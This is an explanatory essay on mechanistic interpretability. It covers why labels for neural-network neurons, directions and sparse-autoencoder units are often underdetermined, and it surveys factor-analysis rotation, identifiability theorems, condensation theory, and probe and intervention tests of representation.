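# What a model's internal variables represent when the evidence fits several labels

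## Why one internal variable can fit several labels

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers, and even the people who built a model usually cannot say what a given intermediate quantity represents. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to find out. They look inside trained models for quantities that seem to track something and name them, for example as a neuron for airplanes, a direction for refusal, or a unit for legal clauses. Other researchers then rely on these names to explain why a model gave an answer or to choose which part of it to monitor. But the evidence behind a name often fits other names just as well.

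### What the labels are attached to

When a model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the layer's activations. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for every token (a word or a piece of a word). In BERT, a Google language model from 2018, the list has 768 entries. Each entry is, roughly, a neuron. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use the word only for entries in the middle of a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that transforms each token's list separately. Other writers use it for any entry.

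A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space with *d* dimensions, the activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space. A direction is any arrow in the space, so it is generally a weighted mix of many neurons. If φ is a direction and *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for input *x*, the projection φᵀ*h*(*x*) (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed) measures how strongly the direction is present. Much of the field assumes that activations are approximately sums of such directions, *h*(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ, where αᵢ is the strength of direction *i* on that input. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, finds support for the claim that some concepts work this way and substantial evidence that not all do.

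Researchers turned from neurons to directions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate strongly for several unrelated things. In one well-known case, a neuron in a vision model activates for both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each one over many neurons, along directions that partly overlap.

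A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second, smaller network with an encoder *f*, which turns an activation list **x** into a much longer list consisting mostly of zeros, and a decoder *g*, which rebuilds **x** from the long list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖**x** − *g*(*f*(**x**))‖² + λ‖*f*(**x**)‖₁

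The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total amount of activity in the long list, and λ sets how heavily it counts relative to the first. Each entry of the long list is an SAE unit with its own direction in activation space, and a model can have from a hundred thousand to ten million of them. The formula has no term for meaning. Neurons, directions and SAE units are all internal variables, which are quantities that someone can compute from a model as it runs, and none of them has a built-in name.

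### How researchers make a label

To label a variable, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, record the variable's value on each piece, and write a phrase describing what the pieces with the highest values share. People used to do this by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions for the 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and since then a second language model has normally read the text and written the label.

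Feldhus and Kopf illustrate the labelling process with three top texts about childhood memories, a deep appreciation for science, and the rewarding side of a career. The resulting label is "Personal experiences or opinions". "First-person statements" and "warm reflections on one's own life" would also be reasonable, and the three texts give no reason to prefer any of these labels. Feldhus and Kopf add that the wording depends on the prompt and on which model writes it, and that language models tend to write broad, generic summaries. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines four SAE units that are active on the word "growing" and finds that the automatic label for one of them looks somewhat inaccurate when compared with the unit's top activations.

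Researchers can also label a unit by turning it up and observing the effect. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), they feed a vision model a blank white image, turn up a single SAE unit, and let the attached language model describe the picture. The label then doesn't depend on a set of images that activate the unit most, but it still requires trusting the language model's description.

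*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of inputs matters by comparing the sentences that most strongly activated the same neurons in different bodies of text. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora all asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia reported events and opened with a date, and those from online novels described characters taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles" with some confidence. Across four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

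Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a control, and its results are more worrying than the rest of the paper. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that came from neurons, and in only 4 of 29 random sets. But they also both found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets that came from random directions, which are arbitrary mixes of neurons that there is no reason to think the model uses. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences that are close together there tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction within one corpus will therefore be close together, and so similar, whether or not the direction represents anything. BERT is an old model, but the worry still applies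 to more recent work. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that automatic labels score about as well on SAEs for randomly initialised models as on SAEs for trained ones.

The label given to a neuron in a vision model also depends on the dataset used to choose it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labels neurons by measuring how much the image region that activates a neuron overlaps with regions that people have marked as "bird" or "stove", for example. With one collection of marked images, neuron 47 is labeled "pool table", with an overlap of 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match. With another, it is labeled "airplane", with an overlap of 0.079. Each label scores almost zero on the other collection. Even the highest scores are low, so the method is choosing the best of several poor fits.

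### The variable and its content

Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability papers use it both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers have long distinguished the vehicle of a representation, which here is the internal variable that has causes and effects inside the model, from its content, which is whatever that variable represents.

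Identifying a variable and knowing what it represents are separate problems. Researchers can be sure that a certain direction exists, and that changing it alters the output, without knowing its content. They can also be fairly sure that a model represents the language of its input somewhere without knowing which variable does so. Williams and colleagues take a more basic question from the philosophy of mind, which is what makes a variable represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. The answer could depend on the inputs that activate the variable, the behaviour it helps to produce, or its relations to other variables, and these may support different labels.

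The recipe for labels identifies content only indirectly, through a label's extension, which is the set of things the label applies to. Two labels can share an extension but differ in meaning. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply, as far as anyone knows, to the same animals. Räz (2023) observes in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that the methods for finding concepts inside networks rely on extensions, and only on partial ones, since nobody can show a model every airplane. A partial extension doesn't settle the meaning, and Räz suggests that where a person sees a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

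### Where the evidence runs short

The most familiar cause is a gap in the test inputs. If every cheerful review in the data is about restaurants and every angry one is about airlines, "positive sentiment" and "restaurants" fit the same variable equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the general point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up does not reveal the difference, but a magnet does. They argue that evidence identifies only a class of hypotheses that the interactions so far cannot distinguish, not a single hypothesis within it. In the review example, cheerful reviews of airlines would distinguish the two labels, but someone has to think of collecting them.

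A second shortfall is in the vocabulary. A variable may be active on most legal language, some religious texts and a few recipes, for a reason that no English word captures. "Legal language", "formal instructions" and "archaic phrasing" will then each fit part of its activity, and none will fit better than the others. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that we should expect this because machines and people divide up the world differently, and it proposes coining new words for what the machines have learned. The paper concedes that a new word lets people refer to such a concept without necessarily understanding it. The problem is worse for methods that choose labels from a fixed list. Räz compares them to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "argument from a bad lot", that the best hypothesis on a list may be false because the true one was never on it.

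The third shortfall comes earlier than the other two, because the choice of variable is itself open. Suppose an autoencoder has one unit for speech and one for music. Joshi and colleagues show that if one scrambles the units with any reversible transformation *a*, and has the decoder unscramble them, the reconstruction is exactly as good as before:

‖**x** − *g*(*f*(**x**))‖² = ‖**x** − (*g*∘*a*)((*a*⁻¹∘*f*)(**x**))‖²

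In the scrambled version, each unit may be a blend of speech and music, so "speech" is no longer the right label for any of them. The sparsity penalty in an SAE rules out many such scramblings, but several sparse solutions can still do about equally well. Reconstruction also can't help when two things always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no objective of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

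Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the unit of analysis is itself a hypothesis, to be tested and, if necessary, abandoned. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about the best-known direction, which makes a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Its effect on refusal does not show that it is the model's only or complete representation of refusal. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network must have one correct decomposition.

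### Underdetermined, indeterminate, polysemantic

All three shortfalls leave a label underdetermined, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one label, though further evidence might decide between them. A label is indeterminate if no possible evidence would decide, because there is no further fact about which label is right. More experiments can therefore help resolve underdetermination but not indeterminacy.

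Underdetermination is easy to confuse with indeterminacy. Räz presents his example of the plane and the shiny tube as a version of the indeterminacy of reference, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine described in *Word and Object* (1960). But we could tell those two labels apart with a picture of a shiny barred tube that is not a plane, so the example as it stands looks like underdetermination. Quine's own example is harder to settle, because its two candidate meanings always occur together. He imagined a linguist who hears a foreign word whenever a rabbit runs past, and asked what could show that it means "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit parts". The analogous labels for the neuron would be "plane" and "undetached plane parts", which no picture could distinguish.

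Polysemanticity concerns what a neuron represents, whereas underdetermination concerns how much anybody knows about what it represents. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both strongly activate it and changing its value affects the behaviour associated with each. We could therefore know for certain that a polysemantic neuron represents "cats or cars", yet be unable to choose among five labels for a neuron that represents only one thing. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. The patterns for neuron 221 could mean that it represents several things, one complicated thing that no obvious phrase describes, or nothing that should count as content.

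Conversely, one label can be true of many variables and so fail to distinguish between them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, re-examined 722 SAE units from two language models that human experts had labelled. He found only 235 different labels among them, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 units in 18 layers. The experts' notes record differences between these units that the label omits. For example, one is active in algebra and another in several languages. The corpus is heavy on grammatical number, so 101 is probably not typical.

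### Probes, interventions and the four views

Researchers have two main tools for going beyond top examples. One is a probe, a small classifier they train on the model's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

An intervention changes an internal variable while the model runs, for instance by setting it to zero, increasing it, or replacing it with its value on another input. If the output changes, the variable affects the model's behaviour, but the change may fit several accounts of what the variable does.

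There are four main views on what to do when several labels fit the evidence. The first is that several labels fit because researchers have the wrong variables, so they need to find the right ones before naming them. The second is that a variable's correct label depends on how the rest of the network uses it. The third is that an honest description gives every label the evidence has not ruled out, perhaps arranged in a lattice from narrow to broad. The fourth is that labels are tools, better or worse for a given purpose, and there is no further fact about which one is correct. The disagreement depends largely on three questions about evidence: whether repeated analyses of a model find the same variables, whether probes and interventions can separate rival labels, and how anyone can score a label when nobody knows the true one.

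## The view that the right variables can be recovered and then named

Suppose a language model has one direction for French text and another for legal text, and a researcher examines an axis halfway between them. That axis is active on French novels, on English contracts and, most of all, on French contracts. "French" fits part of its activity and "legal" fits another part, but no rewording fits all of it well. The first of the four views holds that this is the usual situation, and that labels look arbitrary because researchers are labelling mixtures. On this view, most of the rival labels would no longer fit if researchers used the right axes, and structure in the data determines which axes are right.

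Defenders of this view therefore need a rule for choosing axes and a reason to think that the rule finds something that was already there. Statisticians argued about both long before anyone studied the internals of neural networks.

### Rotation in factor analysis

Early in the twentieth century, psychologists who gave people batteries of tests noticed that the scores were correlated. People who did well on vocabulary, for instance, tended to do well on reading. Factor analysis explains such correlations by a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors. In the standard model, a person's list of scores **x** is

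**x** = Λ**f** + **e**

Here **f** holds the person's factors, Λ is a table of loadings (how much each factor contributes to each test), and **e** is the part specific to each test. If the factors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, they affect the predicted correlations only through the product ΛΛᵀ.

Rotating the factor axes by any rotation *R* replaces Λ with Λ*R* and **f** with *R*ᵀ**f**. The predicted scores stay the same, because Λ*RR*ᵀ**f** = Λ**f**, and so do the correlations, because (Λ*R*)(Λ*R*)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. One analyst could therefore report a verbal factor and a spatial factor, and another a general factor and a contrast between verbal and spatial skill, and no set of scores would favour either description.

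L. L. Thurstone's answer, set out at length in *Multiple-Factor Analysis* (1947), was to choose the rotation with "simple structure", in which each test depends on as few factors as possible, so most loadings are zero. He argued that such a clear pattern would rarely arise by accident. The sparsity penalty in an SAE closely resembles his rule, but it favors few active units per input rather than few factors per test.

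Louis Guttman described a separate problem in 1955 that remains even when everyone agrees on the loadings. Suppose the tests predict a factor with correlation ρ. The factor is the sum of a predicted part and a remainder that is unrelated to every test. Reversing the sign of the remainder gives a new factor that fits the model and all the scores exactly as well. The correlation between the two versions is 2ρ² − 1, which is 0.62 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.71 it is about zero, so two analysts could rank the same people in unrelated orders and both be consistent with all the evidence.

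This problem doesn't arise directly for an SAE unit, since anyone can compute the unit's value exactly from the activations, but it does arise if the activations reflect a concept only noisily. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example in which *u* is observed half the time and *v* half the time. One explanation has a hidden concept *a* present three-quarters of the time and *b* the rest of the time, where *a* produces *u* two-thirds of the time and *v* otherwise, and *b* always produces *v*. Another has concepts *c* and *d* present equally often, with *c* always producing *u* and *d* always producing *v*. Both predict these frequencies exactly. But when *v* is observed, *a* and *b* are equally likely under the first explanation, whereas *d* is certain under the second. The first explanation attributes more of the randomness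 to measurement, and less to the concepts, than the second does.

Critics of factor analysis also objected to the naming itself. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the complaint that investigators name their factors and then treat them as having a reality of their own, although a latent (unobserved) variable never contains more than the observed variables and the specification of the model. Defenders of the recovery view have to show that the data contribute more to the result than these critics allow.

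### How the data can choose the axes

A two-dimensional case shows that they can contribute a good deal. The penalty on a code is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, as in the second term of the SAE objective. The comparison is between the original axes and axes turned by 45 degrees.

| Input | Code on the original axes | Cost | Code on the turned axes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
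| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 | (0, −1.41) | 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly, so reconstruction can't decide between them. If the data consist of the first two inputs, the sparsity rule selects the original axes, which have a penalty of 1, over the turned axes, which have a penalty of 1.41. If the data consist of the last two, it selects the turned axes, because their penalty is 1.41 and that of the original axes is 2. The rule is the same in both cases, so the data must determine which axes it selects. This is what defenders of the view mean when they say that structure fixes the variables.

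The rule can also fail to select a pair of axes. If the inputs form a round Gaussian cloud (a bell curve of the same width in every direction), the average penalty is about 1.60 on any pair.

A different difficulty arises when a dictionary has more units than the space has dimensions, as SAEs normally do. Suppose (1, 0) stands for French text, (0, 1) for legal text and (1, 1) for a French contract. With two units, the code for a French contract is one part French and one part legal, and its sparsity penalty is 2. Adding a third unit of length 1 that points in the direction of French contracts reduces the penalty to 1.41. The sparsity rule therefore favours a dedicated "French contracts" unit even if the model itself treats such a text as both French and legal. The number of variables to name then depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chose.

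### What an identifiability theorem assumes and delivers

Identifiability theorems make the claim about structure exact. In the version by Squires and Ravikumar, the concepts are hidden random quantities with some distribution *Q*, and a mixing rule *K* turns them into activations. Researchers see only the distribution of the activations. They choose a class of candidate pairs (*Q*, *K*) and decide which changes count as harmless, usually reordering or rescaling the concepts. A pair is identifiable if every other pair in the class that yields the same distribution of activations differs from it only by a harmless change. The theorem doesn't cover explanations outside the chosen class.

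Their main result, the intersection theorem, reduces the problem to comparing two sets. Consider any reversible redescription of the concepts, such as a rotation. The set 𝒯(𝒬) contains the redescriptions that leave the concepts with a distribution the class allows. The set 𝒯(𝒦) contains those that an allowed mixing rule can absorb. A redescription can escape notice only if it belongs to both sets. Under some technical conditions, the concepts are identifiable if

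𝒯(𝒬) ∩ 𝒯(𝒦) ⊆ *G*

where *G* is the set of harmless changes.

Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, shows how this works. It assumes that the mixing is linear and reversible, so 𝒯(𝒦) contains every reversible linear map. It also assumes that the concepts are statistically independent and have variance 1. The two sets then share only the rotations and reflections. This is the factor-analysis problem again, since a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if at most one of the concepts has a Gaussian distribution, only reorderings and flips of sign remain. But if the mixing can be any reversible function, not just a linear one, independence alone gives no useful guarantee.

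For sparse codes, the assumptions are that the mixing is linear and that at most *s* concepts are active at once. The concepts are then identifiable up to reordering and rescaling if the "spark" of the set of concept directions is greater than 2*s*. The spark is the smallest number of directions that can sum to zero with nonzero weights. If two different codes, each with at most *s* active concepts, gave the same activations, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*s* directions that equals zero, which a spark greater than 2*s* rules out.

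The directions for French, legal and French contracts fail this test when two concepts can be active together. The third direction is a scaled sum of the first two, so the spark is 3 and the theorem covers only inputs with one active concept. This is why a French contract had two valid codes. Exact cancellation among a few directions would be a coincidence in a trained SAE, but near-cancellation is enough for two codes to fit almost equally well. Squires and Ravikumar note that the class of models corresponding to ordinary SAEs does not impose the spark condition, so it lacks the guarantee, though a researcher can check a trained SAE for identifiability afterwards.

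Another assumption of the theorem for sparse codes is that every combination of up to *s* concepts has a nonzero probability of occurring. Real text doesn't satisfy this, because some topics never appear together and others always do. The theorem also assumes that the full distribution of activations is known, but a real analysis has only a finite sample, and its training run may stop short of the best solution.

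Whether the right variables can be recovered matters in practice for interventions. To intervene on a concept, a researcher translates the activations into concepts, changes one, and translates back. If two sets of concepts fit the activations equally well, the "same" change will produce different activations depending on which set the researcher uses. This is a real concern for SAEs, since training one twice from different random starting points can give quite different units.

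Other theorems rely on variety in the data instead of sparsity. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, compare classes of observations. For example, someone who sees only airplanes can't separate wings from engines, but can do so by also looking at birds, which have only wings, and cars, which have only engines. They show that, with enough diversity across classes, one can identify the hidden concepts without assuming what type they are or what functions connect them to the data. Where there is too little diversity, local comparisons still give guarantees for some of the concepts. These partial guarantees are more realistic than an all-or-nothing result, and researchers can use them to see where to look for more data. But the result depends on the classes compared, and nobody has a list of the relevant classes for a language model.

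*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) applies the approach to language models directly. It assumes that the model's possible next tokens are varied enough, in the sense that the differences between their output vectors span the whole activation space. It also assumes that the context nearly determines the hidden concepts, leaving almost no doubt about, say, whether a passage is sarcastic. The activations *f*(*x*) for a context *x* are then approximately

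*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** · ℓ(*x*) + **b**

where ℓ(*x*) lists the logarithms of the probabilities that each concept takes each of its values given *x*, **A** is a fixed table of weights and **b** is a constant. This gives some theoretical support to the common assumption that activations are sums of directions. But it delivers a mixture and not a list of concepts. Someone still has to undo **A**, and if there are more concept values than dimensions, that takes a further assumption such as sparsity. The second assumption also looks weakest where labels are hardest to choose, on ambiguous text.

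*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) studied when one can recover just the concepts that people can interpret, rather than all the hidden factors behind the data. It based its definition of a concept on evidence that models often encode such concepts linearly. That definition covers only part of what models represent, since the survey by Barez and colleagues cites substantial evidence from other researchers that not every concept is linear.

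### Condensation

The theorems so far assume that hidden concepts generated the data and concern whether those concepts can be recovered. In a related approach, the question is when two observers who organise the same data well must arrive at the same hidden variables, whatever produced the data.

*Natural Latents* (2025) is motivated by Quine's problem of translation and treats the simplest case. It considers two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two pages from the same book. A latent variable Λ is natural if a reader can infer it from either page alone and if, once Λ is known, neither page gives any further information about the other. The subject of the book might be such a variable.

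If one observer finds a natural latent Λ and another finds Λ′, they will agree, and the proof is short in the exact case. The two pages are independent given Λ′. Λ is a function of the first page and also of the second, so it is independent of itself given Λ′. This is possible only if Λ′ determines Λ. The same argument with the latents swapped shows that Λ determines Λ′. The observers may use different words, but each can translate the other's variable exactly.

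An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be read off either page with the same result every time, and the pages are independent given that quantity. *Natural Latents* acknowledges that many distributions have no natural latent and that most of the interesting cases are approximate.

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) extends the idea to many latents at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Suppose fluid mechanics needs 30 pages of its own, population dynamics needs 10, and both need the same 20 pages on differential equations. With two self-contained notebooks, the clerk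 fetches 80 pages for a visitor who asks about both subjects, because the equations appear in each. With a single notebook, the clerk fetches 60 pages for any question. With a separate notebook on differential equations, tagged for both subjects, the clerk fetches 50 pages for fluid mechanics, 30 for population dynamics and 60 for both. These are the lowest possible totals, so organising the notebooks efficiently makes differential equations a separate topic.

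In the mathematical version, the questions become observations *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ, and the notebooks become latents *Y*_A, where *A* is the set of observations to which the latent contributes. The latents that contribute to an observation must suffice to rebuild it. The cost of asking about a set of observations *B* is

Σ *H*(*Y*_A | all *Y*_C with *C* strictly containing *A*), summed over every *A* that overlaps *B*

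where *H* is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record something. The conditioning reflects the fact that a clerk who fetches a specific notebook has always fetched the more general ones too. The cost can never fall below *H*(*X*_B), the information in the answers themselves. If it equals that minimum for every *B*, the condensation is perfect.

For any set *A*, the latent at *A* and all the more general latents above it together contain the same information in any two perfect condensations of the same observations. The objectivity theorem, Theorem 6.8 of the paper, covers imperfect condensations. It limits how much uncertainty about one observer's latent can remain for someone who knows a suitable group of the other observer's latents. The group usually has to be a little larger than the exact counterpart, because some information ends up in neighbouring latents. The limit depends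 on how well subsets of the observations determine the latents, and on how far the latents depart from the independence pattern of a perfect condensation.

Eisenstat illustrates the theory with biased dice. Each die has its own unknown bias, and each observation might be the sum of one roll from each of two dice. A die takes part in many observations, and its bias is a latent indexed by all of them. Each observation also has a private latent that records how the rolls fell. Given enough sums, observers can estimate every bias closely, and those who condense the data well will all recover the biases, even if nobody told them there were dice. This works only if each die appears often enough, there are not too many dice, and no two dice appear in nearly the same observations. Two dice that were always rolled together would share a single latent.

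### When two good models match

The agreement in Theorem 6.8 is too loose for this view. To name a variable, a researcher would like each latent in one model to match exactly one latent in the other. In 2026 Eisenstat defined a stricter property, almost perfect condensation, which a model has if it meets three conditions. First, it has few latents. Second, any large enough share of the observations to which a latent contributes nearly determines that latent. Third, if two groups of latents each include every latent more general than their members, the groups share almost no information beyond the latents they have in common. He calls such a model well separated if any two of its latents also contribute to clearly different sets of observations.

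According to Eisenstat, if two almost perfect condensations of the same data are both well separated, their latents match one to one. If only one is well separated, its latents match groups of the other's latents. If neither is, each latent still follows from a small number of latents in the other model. He has not published a proof of any of these three claims, though the 2025 paper includes a proof of Theorem 6.8. Proof sketches exist for two small cases in a related version of the theory. The one-to-one claim may need a further assumption, perhaps that no latent is superfluous.

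A random walk shows why a one-to-one match can be too strict a requirement. A walker moves one step up or down at random at each of 1,000 ticks. To organise the observed positions, an observer picks a tick near the middle, records the position there, does the same within each half, and continues down to single ticks. Once the position at a chosen tick is known, the path before it gives no information about the path after it, so the recorded positions have the independence required of latents whichever ticks the observer picks.

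Suppose one observer makes the first cut at tick 500 and another makes it at tick 480. Their first latents are different quantities, though neither observer has made a mistake. If the second observer also has cuts at ticks 496 and 504, the positions there determine the position at tick 500 to within about 1.4 steps, compared with about 22 steps for someone who knows only where the walk began. A few of one observer's latents therefore correspond to one of the other's. Each observer can nearly reconstruct what the other knows, but "position at tick 500" correctly labels a variable that the second observer doesn't have. Eisenstat leaves open whether a better theorem could do more for cases like this.

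This is a problem for the strong form of the view, because the data have plenty of structure and both observers have captured it, yet no single set of variables is the right one.

### Where the assumptions fail

Some data have no good condensation. A standard example from information theory uses two fair coin flips and a third bit that records whether they differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, so they share no information, but together they determine the third. If each bit gets its own notebook, a visitor who asks about all three reads 3 bits to get 2 bits of information. If the third bit has to be worked out from the notebooks for the two flips, a visitor who asks only about that bit reads 2 bits to get 1. Demski reports that perfect condensation sometimes can't even be approximated, and traces this to interactions of the same general type, in which several variables jointly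 carry information that no pair shares.

Neural networks compute functions like "these two inputs differ" routinely, so it would be rash to treat such cases as exotic.

Natural scenes raise a different problem, because their latents don't always separate cleanly. A good description of a picture might have one latent for the rough position of a tree and others for its branches. The theory works well if the tree is much larger than the branch, because an observer can locate the tree without seeing the branch. At intermediate sizes, information about one is also information about the other. Eisenstat himself sees reasons to doubt that the colours in a visual scene would have an almost perfect condensation.

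The theory also takes the division into observations as given. Demski points out that splitting the world into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on it. He suggests applying condensation to a network by treating its internal activations as the observations, but that requires deciding which quantities count as separate observations. If each of the 768 entries in one of BERT's lists is an observation, then rotating the axes changes the observations, and the latents may change with them. In that case the theorem would determine which latents go with a given set of axes but leave open the original question of which axes to use.

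Condensation also doesn't account for the amount of computation required, which is limited in a network of fixed size. A network might store an answer in a wasteful form because that form is quicker to use two layers later. Demski also finds it hard to justify the rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, except by the theorems it makes possible. And the theory has no ready-made procedure for finding a good condensation in a large model.

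Recovery may still be possible despite these objections, but researchers need to check the assumptions for each model and dataset. The existence of a theorem is not evidence that SAEs have found the right variables. Eisenstat's aims are more modest than the strong form of the view. According to Demski, he is interested in what different agents have in common and doesn't assume that there is one universally correct way to represent things, although the current mathematics does give conditions for a correct set of latents.

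### From a unique variable to a name

Even if the assumptions hold and everyone recovers the same variable, it still has no name. The theorem for sparse codes determines a variable only up to reordering and rescaling, and the rescaling can be negative. If the variable tracks temperature, the theorem allows either "hot" or "cold" as the name for its positive end. Looking at examples would show which is right, but the examples can still fit several labels, as with the cheerful restaurant reviews.

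The same ambiguity arises in the simpler dice example, where two observers could agree to many decimal places on the latent behind a certain group of sums. If the same player always throws the red die first, one observer could call the latent "the bias of the red die" and the other "the luck of whoever throws first". Condensation guarantees that they can translate between their variables, but both labels fit every roll so far. To choose between the labels, someone would have to give the red die to another player.

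Recovery can still remove a real source of rival labels. On the axis halfway between French and legal text, "French" and "legal" each fit part of the activity, and reading more top examples would not have helped. On the recovered axes, each label fits one variable well, so the two no longer compete. Labels for the same variable, such as "legal" and "formal instructions", still compete, and identifiability theorems don't help choose between them. The theorems also describe structure in the data, or in activations collected over the data, and a model could carry that structure without using it.

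## The view that the model's use of a variable fixes its label

Suppose a network receives three digits and has to output the sum of the first two. One layer might carry all three digits, and the next might multiply the part carrying the third by zero. A researcher could train a probe on the first of these layers and read off the third digit every time. The label "the third digit" would correctly describe what the activations contain, but it would explain nothing about the output, which doesn't depend on that digit. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a simple network with the same property and argue that probes cannot directly measure what a variable does.

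The second view holds that labels based on activating examples can always be wrong in this way. The examples show what information is present, and a model's activations contain far more information than the model uses. A label should therefore describe what the later computation uses the variable to represent. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver uses it only to find the way, so for the driver it represents the streets, not the ink.

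### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests. The tests apply to the whole pattern of activations that one part of a model produces over a task's inputs, because a single list of numbers carries information only relative to a way of decoding it.

The first condition is that the activations carry information about the property in the label. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, the amount of information is

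*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can measure the second quantity directly, but a probe's expected loss can never be lower than it. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

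The second condition is that the model uses this information to perform the task. To test this, a researcher alters the activations so that they contain less information about the property, however later layers might plausibly decode them, while leaving information about other properties almost unchanged. The output should then get worse in the way we would expect if the label were correct. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing information about number should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", it might do worse at the task, but that would not be evidence that the activations represented number.

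It is difficult to remove one property and leave everything else unchanged. An intervention meant to remove number might also scramble the information about which noun is the subject. The model's predictions would then waver between "is" and "are" for a different reason, and the intervention would appear to have succeeded. Harding suggests training probes for the properties that appear in rival explanations and checking that the intervention doesn't change their predictions. This only covers rival explanations that someone has thought of, but probes take little compute, so researchers can test many.

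The third condition is that the activations can misrepresent the property. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by shifting the activations until plausible decoders output "noun", again leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the model becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

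If a variable can never be active by mistake, the safest label is always a list of whatever activates it. For a variable that is active on many dogs and one fox, "dogs or that fox" fits every example. But if the model writes about barking and leads in response to the fox, "dog" explains the mistake and the longer label does not. This is probably the view's best argument against labelling a variable only by what activates it.

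### Yetman's defence of representation

Some critics of language models would reject the question of what a model's internal variables represent, because they think the models work like enormous look-up tables that store and retrieve responses. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman argues that at least some language-model behaviour does not work this way, and offers four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change a little, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

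Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Even when they removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, 99.98% of the model's moves were legal in games from the full tree. Memorising games would not explain this. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes that could read from the activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered the activations to flip a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

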